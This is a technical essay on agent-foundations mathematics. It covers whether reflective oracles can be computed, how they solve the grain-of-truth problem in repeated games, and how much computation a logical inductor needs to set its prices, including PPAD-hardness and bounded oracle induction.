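No program can compute such an oracle (this is a derivation). If one could, some *A* could compute the oracle's answer about *A* itself and return the opposite. So the oracle would be no more computable than one for all programs, and Leike and colleagues construct a limit-computable version of the latter. The post's remedy is to forbid nested calls from increasing *n*, so that a program and everything it queries share one limit.

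A reader commented that the post's argument for the existence of these oracles did not seem rigorous, but expected it to work. Theorem 5.1 fills the gap. If we stop every program that reaches a limit of *C* steps and take 0 as its result, no program can write a query longer than *C* bits or make more than *C* calls in a run. The queries of at most *C* bits form a finite list, and the programs in them make calls only on queries from that list, so the theorem's conditions are met. For *C* = 100, there are up to 2.5 × 10³⁰ queries, and the game has up to 5 × 10³² players.

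The post argues that these oracles can solve every problem in NP with a single call. For a formula with *m* variables, let *M* be the program that draws a random assignment and returns 1 if it satisfies the formula. P(*M*) is 0 if no assignment does, and at least 2⁻ᵐ otherwise, so a call with a threshold between these values determines whether the formula is satisfiable. The proof is correct if the threshold is strictly below 2⁻ᵐ. Otherwise, a formula with exactly one satisfying assignment could produce a tie, and the oracle could answer at random. The proof relies entirely on the oracle's precision and involves no self-reference, since the program makes no calls. For 60 variables, the oracle has to distinguish 0 from about 10⁻¹⁸, which an ε-reflective oracle with ε = 0.01 need not do.

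The post's other result is that the oracle can solve any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially many steps. The proof divides the computation among many short programs. Each contains a snapshot of the computer's memory and advances the computation by a few steps. If the computation finishes, the program returns the result. Otherwise it queries the oracle about the program with the next snapshot, using threshold 1/2, and returns the oracle's answer. The same reader found this proof unclear, and another asked for formal statements of the definitions and theorems.

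Working backwards from the last program confirms the proof. That program returns the correct result with certainty, so the oracle's answer about it is correct. The program before it therefore also returns the correct result, and so on back to the first. The computation must end, because one that repeated itself would produce a ring of truth-teller programs, for which several answers are consistent. A step counter in the snapshot prevents repetition and adds only polynomially many bits.

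Every return probability in this chain is 0 or 1, so the result holds for any error ε below 1/2. This implies that the NP result also holds for these errors, since polynomial memory is enough to test all assignments one after another, so only the one-call proof fails.

Another derivation extends the snapshot method to all problems solvable in exponential time. Each program covers one memory cell at one moment, rather than the whole memory, and returns 1 if the cell contains a given symbol at that moment. A cell's content depends only on that cell and its two neighbours one step earlier, so a fixed number of calls is enough. The name of a cell and a moment has polynomial length even if there are exponentially many of each. The probabilities are again all 0 or 1, so this result also holds for any ε below 1/2.

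An oracle for an explicit list of programs lacks this power. If the programs don't refer to one another in a circle, we can evaluate them in order. If they do, finding an ε-reflective oracle is in PPAD. A time limit of *C* steps, by contrast, takes only a few symbols to write but can describe a list of up to about 2^*C* queries. The snapshot programs never form a circle. They are powerful because there are exponentially many of them and one call gives the result of the whole chain.

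One can derive an upper bound on the power of ε-reflective oracles when ε is constant. Rounding the answers of an exact oracle to about log₂(*C*/ε) binary digits changes each return probability by at most ε, so a table of rounded answers is enough. For *C* = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is 14 digits per query. The table is exponentially long, but a computer can check it in exponential time. If every ε-reflective oracle with this limit solves a problem correctly, any valid table proves the right answer, whether it is yes or no. The problem and its complement therefore both belong to NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP. If PPAD were contained in P, a computer could find a valid table in exponential time, and these oracles would solve exactly the problems solvable in exponential time.

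## Can a reflective oracle for all programs be computed at all?

Given enough time, a computer can find a reflective oracle for a finite list of programs to any precision. But the theories of ideal agents need an oracle that answers queries about every program, including those that may never finish. Such an oracle has infinitely many answer probabilities, and it isn't obvious that any algorithm can find them, however long it runs.

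### The existence proof

Fallenstein and colleagues describe an oracle with two infinite lists of numbers between 0 and 1. The list "query" gives the probability that the oracle answers 1 for each pair (*M*, *p*). The list "eval" has one number for each program. If the program always finishes, this number turns out to be the probability that it returns 1. They count a partly run program, together with its memory contents, as another program, so every intermediate state also has an eval number.

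A set of update rules turns any two such lists into new ones. The new query numbers follow the oracle's threshold rule, with eval(*M*) in place of the true probability that *M* returns 1. The new eval number for *M* depends only on what *M* does in its next step:

- If *M* halts with output 0 or 1, the number is that output.
- If *M* takes an ordinary step to state *N*, the number is eval(*N*).
- If *M* tosses a coin, the number is the average of eval for the two possible next states, weighted by the coin's odds.
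- If *M* calls the oracle, the number is the same kind of average, weighted by the query number for that call.

A fixed point is a pair of lists that the rules allow to stay as they are. Induction on the number of steps shows that, at any fixed point, eval(*M*) lies within the limits that the previous section gave for *q*, the number that the oracle compares with the threshold. For a program that runs forever, those limits are 0 and 1, so they impose no constraint.

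The rules cover only one step of a program at a time because return probabilities can jump when the oracle's probabilities change slightly. Suppose a program repeats one oracle call until the answer is 1, then returns 1. If the oracle answers 1 with probability *a*, the program returns 1 with certainty for every *a* above 0, but never finishes if *a* = 0. A map that used return probabilities directly would therefore not have a closed graph. Under the one-step rule, the program's eval number *e* only has to satisfy *e* = *a* + (1 − *a*)*e*. It must be 1 if *a* is above 0 and can be anything if *a* = 0, which closes the graph at the jump.

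Kakutani's theorem covers only finitely many dimensions. Ky Fan extended it in 1952 to compact convex sets in a wide range of infinite-dimensional spaces. The set of all pairs of lists is compact if a sequence of lists converges whenever each coordinate does. Each new number depends on at most three old ones, so one can check the closed-graph condition one coordinate at a time. *Multibit reflective oracles* (Benya_Fallenstein, 2015) gives a version for programs with longer outputs. In a comment there, Cole Wyeth adds that checking this condition with sequences relies on a property that holds here because there are only countably many coordinates.

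### Why no algorithm can compute one

Computing an oracle means computing each of its answer probabilities to any requested precision. Leike and colleagues mention that this is impossible for a reflective oracle that covers all programs, and much the same argument as for time-limited oracles proves it.

Suppose an algorithm could compute a reflective oracle for all programs. Then, for any program that makes no oracle calls, we could compute to within 1/4 the probability that the oracle answers 1 at threshold 1/2, and guess that the program returns 1 if the result is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise. This guess is correct for every program that returns 0 or 1, and arbitrary for the rest. Let *D* be a program that computes the guess about itself and returns the opposite. *D* always returns 0 or 1, so the guess about it must be correct. But *D* returns the opposite of the guess, which is a contradiction,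 so no such algorithm exists.

No algorithm can sort all programs into two groups so that every program that returns 0 is in one group and every program that returns 1 is in the other. Logicians call these two kinds of programs computably inseparable.

The proof also rules out computable oracles that are allowed some error. Every program that matters in the proof returns its output with certainty, so no ε-reflective oracle is computable for any ε below 1/2. Restricting the oracle to programs that always finish doesn't make it computable either. In the previous section's chain of ever longer simulations of a program *A*, every run finishes, and the oracle's answer about the first run amounts to a guess about *A*. Both extensions are derived here.

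### Building one in the limit

Leike and colleagues nevertheless proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce, for each answer probability, a sequence of guesses that converges to the correct value. Wyeth and colleagues extended the result to programs with more than two possible outputs.

The construction lists all queries in a fixed order and works with finite tables called partial oracles. A *k*-partial oracle assigns each of the first *k* queries a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ between 0 and 1. A program run with this table stops after *k* steps, or earlier if it calls the oracle on a query outside the table. When it calls the oracle on a query with entry *a*, it receives 1 with probability *a* − 2⁻ᵏ and 0 with probability 1 − *a* − 2⁻ᵏ, and otherwise stops without an output. If the table is a rounded copy of a true oracle, these probabilities are never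 higher than the true oracle's, so the run gives lower bounds on the program's true probabilities of returning 1 and 0.

A table passes the test if its entry is 1 wherever the lower bound on returning 1 is above *p*, and 0 wherever the lower bound on returning 0 is above 1 − *p*. A computer can check this in finite time by trying every combination of coin tosses and oracle answers.

The search starts with a table for one query and adds one query at a time. At each level it looks for a table that passes the test and changes none of the previous table's entries by more than 2^(−*k*−1). If there is none, it goes back a level and tries another table. It never runs out of tables to try, because rounding the answers of a true reflective oracle gives a passing table at every level. Since each level has finitely many tables, the search revises each level finitely often. The final tables converge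 to a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues call this proof constructive, but it relies on the fixed-point theorem to show that a true oracle exists.

The number of tables grows quickly. With ten queries, each entry has 1,025 possible values, so there are about 10³⁰ tables. But the main obstacle is that nobody can tell when an answer is final.

Suppose the first query asks, with threshold 1/2, about a program that counts for a million steps and then returns 1. If the search starts with the entry 0, this program doesn't require changing that entry for the first 999,999 levels. At the next level, the lower bound on returning 1 rises to 1, so the entry has to be 1. The changes allowed after the first level total less than 1/2, so the search must go back to the beginning. If the program instead ran forever, the entry 0 could be correct, and someone watching the search couldn't tell the two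 cases apart before the millionth level.

No search algorithm, however clever, lets us compute how long to wait before a guess is within a given distance of its final value. If we could compute this, we could wait that long and read off the answer, so the oracle would be computable, which is impossible.

### How far from computable is it?

A set is effectively closed if an algorithm can eventually detect every point outside it, using finitely many digits of finitely many coordinates. The reflective oracles for all programs form such a set. If an oracle is not reflective, then on some query the program returns 1 with probability above *p* while the oracle answers 1 with probability below 1, or the corresponding fault occurs for 0. An algorithm can detect the fault by simulating the program for long enough, with precise enough values for the oracle's probabilities.

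The low basis theorem then implies that every non-empty effectively closed set of such lists contains a low member. An oracle is low if the halting problem for programs that can consult it is no harder than the halting problem for ordinary programs. A reader notes in a comment on *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* that the theorem's result holds for reflective oracles.

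Every low oracle is limit-computable, so the existence of a low reflective oracle strengthens the result of Leike and colleagues that a limit-computable one exists. They also showed that no single program can solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle. With a low reflective oracle, no program can solve it, even one that can read the oracle's exact answer probabilities.

Other reflective oracles can be much more powerful. Their answers about programs that run forever are largely unconstrained, so those answers can encode any information, including the solution to the halting problem. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that some reflective oracles are not even limit-computable.

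The consistent guessing problem in the post's title is to assign 0 or 1 to every program, matching the program's output whenever that output is 0 or 1. The proof that reflective oracles are uncomputable shows that every reflective oracle solves this problem. Conversely, a device that solves it can compute some member of every non-empty effectively closed set of this kind, including some reflective oracle (derived from a standard theorem). According to another comment on the same post, solving the problem is equivalent to computing a model of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers.

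### Uncomputable fixed points in a square

Fixed points can be uncomputable even in two dimensions. *Computability and Analysis, a Historical Approach* (2016) recounts that Orevkov in 1963 and Baigger in 1985 constructed computable maps from a square to itself that have no fixed point with computable coordinates. According to Potgieter's *Computable counter-examples to the Brouwer fixed-point theorem* (2008), Orevkov's map is defined only at computable points and has no continuous extension to the whole square. Baigger's map is continuous on the whole square, so by Brouwer's theorem it has fixed points, all of them uncomputable.

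Baigger's construction also relies on inseparable programs. It needs a computable list of intervals that covers every computable number between 0 and 1 but leaves out some other numbers. One such list contains, for every *n* where the *n*th program returns 0 or 1, the intervals of all numbers whose *n*th binary digit differs from that output. The digits of an uncovered number match the outputs of all programs that return 0 or 1, so the number cannot be computable.

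Pairs of these intervals form rectangles that cover every computable point of the square. As new rectangles appear, the map takes points that are already well inside the covered region and moves them towards a target on the diagonal that is still uncovered. The successive targets converge to an uncomputable fixed point. Each time the target changes, the direction of movement has to turn gradually, which is possible only in two or more dimensions. In one dimension, every computable map has a computable fixed point.

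Brattka, Le Roux and colleagues (2012) measure this difficulty exactly in *Connected Choice and the Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem*. In any fixed dimension of two or more, finding a Brouwer fixed point is equivalent to finding an infinite branch in an infinite binary tree, and also to picking a point from a closed subset of an infinite-dimensional cube. By this measure, a reflective oracle for all programs is no harder to find than a fixed point in a square.

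Testing finer and finer grids will find an ε-fixed point of Baigger's map on the square for any positive ε. But an ε-reflective oracle for all programs is uncomputable even when ε = 0.49. A partial oracle approximates a reflective oracle only on the queries in its table, and it may still be badly wrong about those.

### The grain of truth

Such an oracle mainly provides a solution to a problem about learning in games. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game, update their beliefs about one another by Bayes' rule and choose the best response to those beliefs. Play comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium if each player's initial beliefs give positive probability to what the others will actually do, a condition Kalai and Lehrer called a grain of truth. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs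 about that same class.

It is easy to find a small class of strategies that contains a best response to any belief about which of its members the opponent is using. One example, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, is the class of strategies that cooperate until some chosen round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. Leike and colleagues note that adding tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, destroys this property. The class of all computable strategies also lacks it, because the best response to beliefs about all of them is generally not computable.

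The strategies that programs can compute with one fixed reflective oracle form a suitable class. It contains every computable strategy and a mixture strategy that represents uncertainty about the whole class, just as the oracle-based predictors in the first section include one that covers all the others. Some programs in this mixture may never produce a move, so the oracle assigns the missing probability to definite moves. The class also contains a best response to the beliefs this mixture represents. A player finds this response by using the oracle to compare actions.

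John Nachbar proved that no class of strategies can meet all four of a set of seemingly reasonable conditions. One condition is that for every randomizing strategy in the class, there is a deterministic strategy in the class that only makes moves the randomizing one plays with more than some fixed probability. Wyeth and colleagues show that their class violates this condition. If all the programs are numbered, the class includes a strategy that queries the oracle in round *t* for what program *t* would do next and then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is one of the numbered programs, so in at least one round it makes a move that this contrary strategy never makes.

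A different obstacle, raised by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, does not apply here. They argued that if small random amounts drawn from a continuous range are added to the payoffs in matching pennies, a player's two actions almost never have exactly equal value, so rational players will not randomize. The oracle avoids this problem because the class contains only countably many games and the oracle can adjust beliefs until the values are exactly equal.

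### Convergence without a rate

Wyeth and colleagues prove two theorems about learning. The first covers a computable game that the players repeat forever. Each player knows their own payoffs and sees everyone's moves. They use the mixture strategy as their belief about each opponent and play a best response. With probability 1, their play eventually comes arbitrarily close to the play of an approximate Nash equilibrium.

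The second covers players who do not know the game, or even that other players exist. An example from Leike and colleagues shows that best responses to the players' beliefs are not enough here. Two players repeat matching pennies without knowing the rules. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails and the mismatcher always plays heads, so the matcher wins 2/3 of the time and the mismatcher 1/3. Each could do better, but a player may start out nearly certain that departing from the routine means earning nothing ever again, and so never tries anything else or discovers the mistake.

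The second theorem therefore uses Thompson sampling. A player draws one hypothesis about the world at random according to their current beliefs, plays the best strategy for it for a while, and then draws again. A strategy is an ε-best response if its expected future reward is within ε of the maximum. The theorem states that some limit-computable Thompson sampling strategies have the following property: in every computable game and for every positive ε, the probability that a given player's strategy is an ε-best response tends to 1.

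The theorem also assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that players discount future rewards so that the total stays finite. Players' initial beliefs must be computable with the oracle and give positive probability to every world in the class. All players must use the same oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues admit is hard to justify for real people. Players need not learn what would happen after moves that nobody makes, so their strategies may respond poorly if those moves occur.

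Neither theorem states how many rounds the players need before their strategies are within 0.1 of the best, even for a particular game. In the second theorem, the players learn to respond well only as the number of rounds grows, and within each round they can compute their own move probabilities only in the limit.

### What "arbitrarily closely" means

Wyeth and colleagues write that their solution can be "computationally approximated arbitrarily closely". This is correct in the sense of limit-computable, which they define as approximable to "arbitrary but unknown precision". For any finite number of rounds and any tolerance, the search for the oracle eventually reaches a stage after which the players' move probabilities stay within that tolerance of the ideal ones.

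A real player would have to stop the search at some stage, and any computable rule for choosing the stage makes the player's strategy computable. No computable strategy has the second theorem's guarantee, as the following game shows. Suppose the game computes, to within 0.01, the probability that the player will choose heads next. If the result is at least 1/2, the game pays 1 for tails and nothing for heads; otherwise it does the reverse. This game is computable, so the theorem covers it, but the player earns at most 0.51 per round on average, at least 0.49 less than a best response, which earns 1.

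Stopping the search early can therefore do much more than slightly reduce accuracy, because for every computable stopping rule there is some game in which the player never learns to play well. The ideal strategies avoid this only because no computable game can predict them.

The argument requires the game to simulate the player, which takes at least about as much computation as the player uses, so it does not rule out good play in simpler games. Leike and colleagues suggest that practical methods could be derived from computable approximations of their solution. A guarantee for such methods would have to exclude games that can simulate the player, and neither paper proves such a guarantee.

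## What does a logical inductor pay to set its prices?

A logical inductor can be computed, unlike a reflective oracle for all programs. Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm that outputs a finite list of prices every day, each an exact fraction. This is possible because the prices only have to prevent exploitation by traders that compute their orders in polynomial time. Each day the algorithm limits how much each trader can lose, combines the traders' orders into one, and searches for prices at which the combined order earns almost nothing.

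### Traders, budgets and the firm

A trader is a program that takes the day number *n* and outputs a formula for each sentence it wants to trade. The formula gives the number of shares to buy (negative for selling) as a function of the prices up to and including day *n*. It may use rational constants, addition, multiplication, maxima and the operation 1/max(1, *x*), so the number of shares varies continuously with the prices.

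One trader compares the prices of a sentence φ and its double negation, without interpreting φ. If φ is cheaper, the trader buys a number of shares of φ equal to the price difference in dollars, and sells the same number of shares of the double negation. If φ costs 40 cents and its double negation costs 50, the trader buys a tenth of a share of φ, sells a tenth of a share of the double negation, and makes one cent whether φ is true or false.

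A deductive process, such as a theorem prover, adds to a list of proved sentences each day. A world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day *n* if it is consistent with the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" and with everything proved so far. A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, across all days and all worlds plausible on each day, is bounded below but not above.

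The algorithm enforces a lower limit by giving traders budgets. Suppose a trader with a budget of $1 has lost 60 cents in some plausible world, and today's order could lose another 80 cents there. The algorithm halves the order, so that the trader's total loss in that world cannot exceed $1. In general, it scales the order down until the trader cannot go over budget in any plausible world. If the trader has already used up its budget in some world that was plausible at the time, the algorithm cancels the order.

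Nobody knows in advance how large a budget a successful trader needs, so on day *n* a component called the trading firm runs each of the first *n* traders with every whole-dollar budget. It multiplies the orders of trader *k* with budget *b* by 2^(−*k*−*b*) and adds them up. The firm's total loss is at most the sum of *b* · 2^(−*k*−*b*) over all *k* and *b*, which is $2. If some trader could exploit the market, its scaled-down copy with a large enough budget would earn without limit while the other copies together lost at most $2, so the firm would exploit the market too.

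The market maker therefore has to limit the profits of only one trader, the firm. It sets prices at which the firm earns at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day *n* in any world, so the firm earns at most $1 in total.

### The fixed point and the search that replaces it

The firm's order depends on today's prices, and the right prices depend on the order. Garrabrant and colleagues handle this circle with a price-adjustment map. If *Pᵢ* is the price of sentence *i* and *Tᵢ*(*P*) is the number of shares ordered at prices *P*, the new price is

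max(0, min(1, *Pᵢ* + *Tᵢ*(*P*))).

The map is continuous, so Brouwer's theorem gives it a fixed point, even though adding shares to dollars makes no economic sense. At the fixed point, the trader either leaves a sentence alone, buys it at $1, or sells it at $0. None of these makes a profit in any world, because a share is always worth between $0 and $1.

Applying the map repeatedly does not always lead to the fixed point. For example, suppose a trader orders 10(0.8 − *P*) shares of one sentence when its price is *P*. The fixed point is 0.8, but a price that starts at 0.5 goes to 1, then alternates between 0 and 1.

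Garrabrant and colleagues use brute-force search instead. The market maker tries lists of rational prices for the traded sentences one by one until it finds one where the order earns at most 2⁻ⁿ in every world. Such a list exists because the profit varies continuously with the prices and is at most zero at the exact fixed point, so it stays below 2⁻ⁿ at rational prices close enough to that point.

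The market maker tests a list of prices by computing the trader's profit under all 2ᵏ assignments of true and false to the *k* traded sentences. Checking one assignment would be enough, because even inconsistent assignments count, so the trader always profits most when every sentence it buys is true and every sentence it sells is false. Computing that profit takes only *k* steps.

The number of price lists is a bigger problem. Garrabrant and colleagues state no bound on the running time and call it "underspecified", because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. We can still derive the size of the search on an evenly spaced grid if we assume that no order changes by more shares than the largest change in any price. Moving from the exact fixed point to the nearest grid point leaves prices of 0 and 1 unchanged and changes each order by at most half the grid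 spacing. The *k* orders together then earn at most *k*/2 times the spacing. To keep this to at most 2⁻ⁿ, the grid needs *k* · 2^(*n*−1) + 1 prices per sentence.

| Sentences traded on day 10 | Prices per sentence | Price lists |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,537 | 3.6 billion |
| 10 | 5,121 | about 10³⁷ |

Each additional day doubles the number of prices per sentence, so the number of lists grows about eightfold for three sentences and about a thousandfold for ten.

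Orders can also be far more sensitive to prices than this assumption allows. A formula may reuse an intermediate result, so a trader can start with 2 and square it *m* times to get *c* = 2^(2ᵐ). Suppose it then orders *c*(1/2 − *P*²) shares of a sentence. The fixed point is 1/√2, which is irrational, and the square of any rational price *a*/*b* differs from 1/2 by at least 1/(2*b*²). From day 3 on, a market maker that faces only this trader therefore needs a price whose denominator is at least 2^(2^(*m*−1)). For *m* = 30, that is more than 500 million binary digits. This bound is also a derivation, not a published theorem.

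The same growth lengthens the firm's list of budgets, which increase in one-dollar steps up to a bound on the total amount the trader could ever trade. With ten squarings, the list can contain more than 10³⁰⁰ budgets. Doubling the budget at each step instead would reduce the number to about a thousand.

Garrabrant and colleagues mention that one could restrict traders to piecewise-linear formulas. The price-adjustment map would then be piecewise linear in today's prices, so it would have a fixed point with rational coordinates, and finding one would be in PPAD. The budgets would also have to change, because they multiply each order by a factor that depends on today's prices.

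### Why pricing is as hard as finding a Brouwer fixed point

Pricing remains hard even when orders change gradually with prices. To turn a Brouwer problem into a pricing problem, let *f* be a continuous map from the *d*-dimensional unit cube to itself that the trading language can express. Take *d* sentences and let a trader order *fᵢ*(*P*) − *Pᵢ* shares of sentence *i* at prices *P*.

If the trader buys sentence *i*, it gains 1 − *Pᵢ* per share when the sentence is true. Since *fᵢ*(*P*) is at most 1, this gain is at least *fᵢ*(*P*) − *Pᵢ*, the number of shares bought. If the trader sells, it gains *Pᵢ* per share when the sentence is false, and since *fᵢ*(*P*) is at least 0, this is at least the number of shares sold. In both cases the profit on the sentence is at least the square of the order. In the world where every bet wins,

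profit ≥ (*f*₁(*P*) − *P*₁)² + … + (*f_d*(*P*) − *P_d*)².

If the order earns at most δ² in every world, the right-hand side is at most δ². Then *f* moves *P* by at most δ, so the prices are a δ-fixed point of *f*.

For the forecast that had to satisfy *x* = 1 − *x*², the trader orders 1 − *P*² − *P* shares at price *P*. At 50 cents, it buys a quarter of a share and could earn 12.5 cents. The market maker has to raise the price to about 61.8 cents, the accurate forecast, to eliminate this possible profit.

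The derivation requires the market maker to take into account the world where every bet wins. The algorithm's market maker takes every assignment into account, so the derivation works for any *d* sentences. A market maker that used only plausible worlds would have the same problem if the sentences were logically independent, meaning that every combination of true and false was still possible.

The trading language can express maps whose fixed points are hard to find. The earlier map, whose fixed points are ε-reflective oracles, is one of these when each program makes only a few oracle calls, because it then uses only sums, products and ramps, all of which the language allows. A trader can assign one sentence to each query and order the map's output minus the price. If the order earns very little in every world, applying the map once to the prices gives an oracle with a tolerance only slightly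 above ε. Finding such an oracle is PPAD-hard for every constant ε below 1/2, so pricing this order is PPAD-hard too. This holds even though the orders change gradually with prices and the permitted profit can be a small constant instead of 2⁻ⁿ.

Conversely, if the orders are neither too large nor too steep, any accurate enough approximate fixed point of the price-adjustment map meets the market maker's requirement. Pricing such orders is therefore in PPAD.

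A market maker could also accept a small fixed loss per sentence, which would allow a few prices to be badly wrong. Finding such prices is still PPAD-hard if the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture holds, because a trader can express every gate in the conjecture's circuits and the profit inequality limits the share of gates that fail.

### Could a different inductor avoid the search?

The hardness shown so far concerns one algorithm's market maker. The definition of a logical inductor rules out only long-run exploitation, and a trader that orders *f*(*P*) − *P* will usually earn nothing in the long run, because the truth of the sentences it trades is unrelated to *f*. One can derive a result about every logical inductor by using sentences about the market's own prices, whose truth can be tied to *f*.

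Suppose an efficient procedure writes a list of programs for each day *n*, and each program makes a few calls to an oracle about others on the list, with threshold 1/2. Each program has a corresponding sentence, whose price on day *n* is used as the probability that the oracle answers 1 about that program. The sentence is true exactly when the program would return 1 with probability above 1/2 if the oracle answered with these probabilities.

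A trader can express that return probability as a formula in the prices. If the probability is clearly above 1/2 and the sentence costs less than 99 cents, the trader buys. If it is clearly below 1/2 and the sentence costs more than one cent, the trader sells. Both trades are certain to win. The only danger is that unsettled bets pile up because proofs arrive slowly. Garrabrant and colleagues prevent this in one of their proofs by using a trader that never has more than one share in open bets, and the same limit works here.

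If such bets were available on infinitely many days, this trader would exploit the market. So for every logical inductor, there is a day after which its slightly rounded prices form an ε-reflective oracle for each day's list. Every logical inductor thus solves all but finitely many of the fixed-point problems in any efficiently written sequence.

This does not make logical induction PPAD-hard in the usual sense, because the inductor receives one prescribed list a day instead of an arbitrary input, and nobody can say on which day its answers become reliable. But if no algorithm could solve some efficiently generated sequence of lists within a given running time, no logical inductor could run within that time either.

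### Budgets require solving satisfiability

Enforcing budgets is NP-hard, though the fixed-point search almost certainly is not. Let *F* be any logical formula built from undecided sentences, and suppose a trader with a budget of $1 wants to sell two shares of *F* at 40 cents each. The trader would lose $1.20 if *F* were true. If some plausible world makes *F* true, the algorithm must cut the order to five sixths of its size. If *F* is contradictory, the algorithm can leave the order unchanged. It therefore has to determine whether *F* is satisfiable, even on the first day, before the deductive process has proved anything. By this derivation, finding fixed points quickly would not be enough to make the algorithm fast.

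A faster method is to count a trader's possible losses over all assignments, consistent or not, as the market maker does. But this would restrict a trader that buys φ and sells its double negation. The trader faces no real risk, but the method would count its loss in the impossible world where φ is false and its double negation is true. If the deductive process never settled φ, the trader would eventually use up its budget, and the two prices could stay apart forever. The inductor would then lose Garrabrant and colleagues' guarantee that its prices become logically consistent in the limit, even for sentences that are neither provable nor refutable.

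Traders that bet only on sentences that will eventually be proved or refuted can limit their own risk by keeping at most one share in open bets. Ideally, such a trader would check each day whether the sentences proved so far settle its earlier bets, but this check may also take exponentially long. The trader therefore runs the check for at most *n* steps on day *n* and treats a bet as open until a check shows that it is settled, which slows its profits but does not stop them.

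### Prices take longer to compute than trades

No logical inductor can compute its prices in polynomial time, even if every fixed point is easy to find. Suppose a market did. For each day *n*, consider the sentence "the price of this sentence on day *n* is below 1/2". A trader could run the market's algorithm and read the price before placing its order. It would buy one share if the price was below 1/2 and sell one otherwise, and it would gain at least 50 cents on every bet. By waiting for each bet to be settled before making the next, it could keep its risk bounded and exploit the market. (This argument is also a derivation.)

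The rule that orders must vary continuously with prices does not prevent this. The trader makes its yes-or-no comparison while computing its order, and the order itself is a constant. Against a real logical inductor, the strategy fails only because the trader runs out of time before it has determined the price.

*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) presents logical induction as a precise way for "a computationally bounded agent" to judge whether an unfamiliar program will cooperate before the agent has found a proof either way. The traders are limited to polynomial time, but an agent that sets the prices itself needs more time than any of them.

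Running the traders may not by itself take much longer than polynomial time, because the trading firm can introduce new ones very slowly. Most of the computation then goes to the fixed-point search and the budget checks.

Reducing the computation each day requires would not tell us how many days the inductor needs. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function can give, for every theorem and every ε, a day after which the theorem's price stays above 1 − ε. With such a function, a computer could decide whether any sentence is a theorem by running two searches at once, one for a proof and one for an ε for which the price is at or below 1 − ε after the day the function gives. The second search would succeed for any sentence that is not a theorem, because its limiting price is below $1. But no algorithm can decide which sentences are theorems of a theory that can describe all computations.

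### Bounded oracle induction

A variant called bounded oracle induction uses a time-bounded reflective oracle for both the price search and the budget checks. The market is a program that outputs a random string of bits, and each bit represents whether one basic sentence is true. The price of a claim about the bits is the probability that the string satisfies it.

On turn *t* the program draws a random trader and a random budget, choosing budget *b* with probability 2⁻ᵇ. The trader outputs a constraint, such as "bit 5 is 1 or bit 9 is 0", and the program then outputs a string from its own distribution, conditioned on that constraint. It fixes the string one bit at a time, measuring its own output probabilities by bisection with calls to the oracle. The market thus queries the oracle about itself, and the oracle's consistent answers provide the fixed point.

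If the trader runs too long, might exceed its budget, or outputs a constraint that no string can satisfy, the program uses a constraint that every string satisfies, which amounts to copying its own distribution. With probability 2^(−*t*−3), the program skips the traders and outputs a uniformly random string, so that no string becomes too improbable to measure.

Profits come from a betting game in which the trader and the market each spread one dollar over the possible strings. If string *x* is correct, the trader gets back its stake on *x* divided by the market's stake on *x*. Suppose a trader names a constraint to which the market assigns 25% probability. The trader's stake on every permitted string is four times the market's, so it receives $4 if the constraint holds and nothing otherwise. Buying four shares at 25 cents each would be the same bet.

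Traders can query the oracle about today's prices and act on a sharp threshold, such as buying only below 50 cents. Their orders no longer need to vary continuously with price, because the oracle can randomize at the threshold.

The oracle also replaces the search through possible worlds. To check a budget, the market queries the oracle about a program that picks an earlier day and a string at random. The program returns 1 if the string was plausible on that day and the trader may be over budget in it. A query with a low enough threshold detects any such case. The market checks constraints with the one-call satisfiability test described earlier.

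How powerful the oracle must be depends on the traders' time limit *f*(*t*) and the number of bits *l*(*t*) in the string. It has to cover programs with running times up to the order of

*l*³ + *t*³*l*² + *l f* + *f* log *f*.

If traders have *t*² steps and the string has 2*t* bits, this is on the order of *t*⁵. Not counting the time needed to compute the oracle's answers, such a market runs in polynomial time.

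However, an oracle for all programs with such a time limit can solve every problem solvable in exponential time, as derived earlier, so no polynomial-time algorithm can replace it. The oracle must also be extremely precise. Each bisection takes *l* + log₂ *l* + 2*t* + 7 calls, with the logarithm rounded up. On turn 10, with a string of 20 bits, that is 52 calls, which locate a probability to within about 10⁻¹⁶. An oracle with a tolerance of 0.01 could not do this. Oracle induction therefore shows how to describe a market as one short program that refers to itself, but it does not reduce the computation needed to run the market.

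No trader that runs in time below *f*(*t*) can exploit an oracle inductor. Whether oracle inductors have all the other properties of logical inductors depends on a conjecture. The betting game can reproduce an ordinary trade only if a trader can evaluate the trade in polynomial time and the trade could never lose more than $1, even if every share bought became worthless and every share sold paid out. Almost all the traders in the proofs of Garrabrant and colleagues stay within this one-dollar limit. The exceptions are in the proof that forecasts have no systematic bias when feedback arrives in time and the proof that conditioning an inductor on new axioms gives another inductor. The conjecture is that traders within the limit can replace them in both proofs.

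A second conjecture is that some ordinary polynomial-time trader exploits some oracle inductor and some polynomial-time trader in the betting game exploits some logical inductor, so neither kind of market would be stronger than the other. Traders in the betting game can choose constraints at random, which lets them bet on more combinations than an ordinary trader has time to write down.

Kusum uses a similar idea with the unbounded oracle. In Kusum's version, a hypothesis may predict only some of the bits in a sequence and copy the main predictor's forecasts for the rest. For example, it might predict only that every even bit repeats the bit before it. Kusum proves that the main predictor's total logarithmic loss, a standard penalty for giving low probability to what happens, exceeds the hypothesis's loss by at most a constant that depends on the length of the hypothesis's description. The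 predictor therefore learns the pattern even if the odd bits follow no computable rule. A trader in bounded oracle induction can likewise contribute partial knowledge by specifying a constraint on a few bits and leaving the rest to the market.

### Weaker traders and fewer days

The polynomial time limit for traders is a convention. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their method works just as well with linear-time traders, but the resulting market lacks some of the properties they prove. For instance, its prices cannot be expected to reflect a pattern that takes quadratic time to detect. The argument from self-referential sentences still applies, so the prices would take more than linear time to compute.

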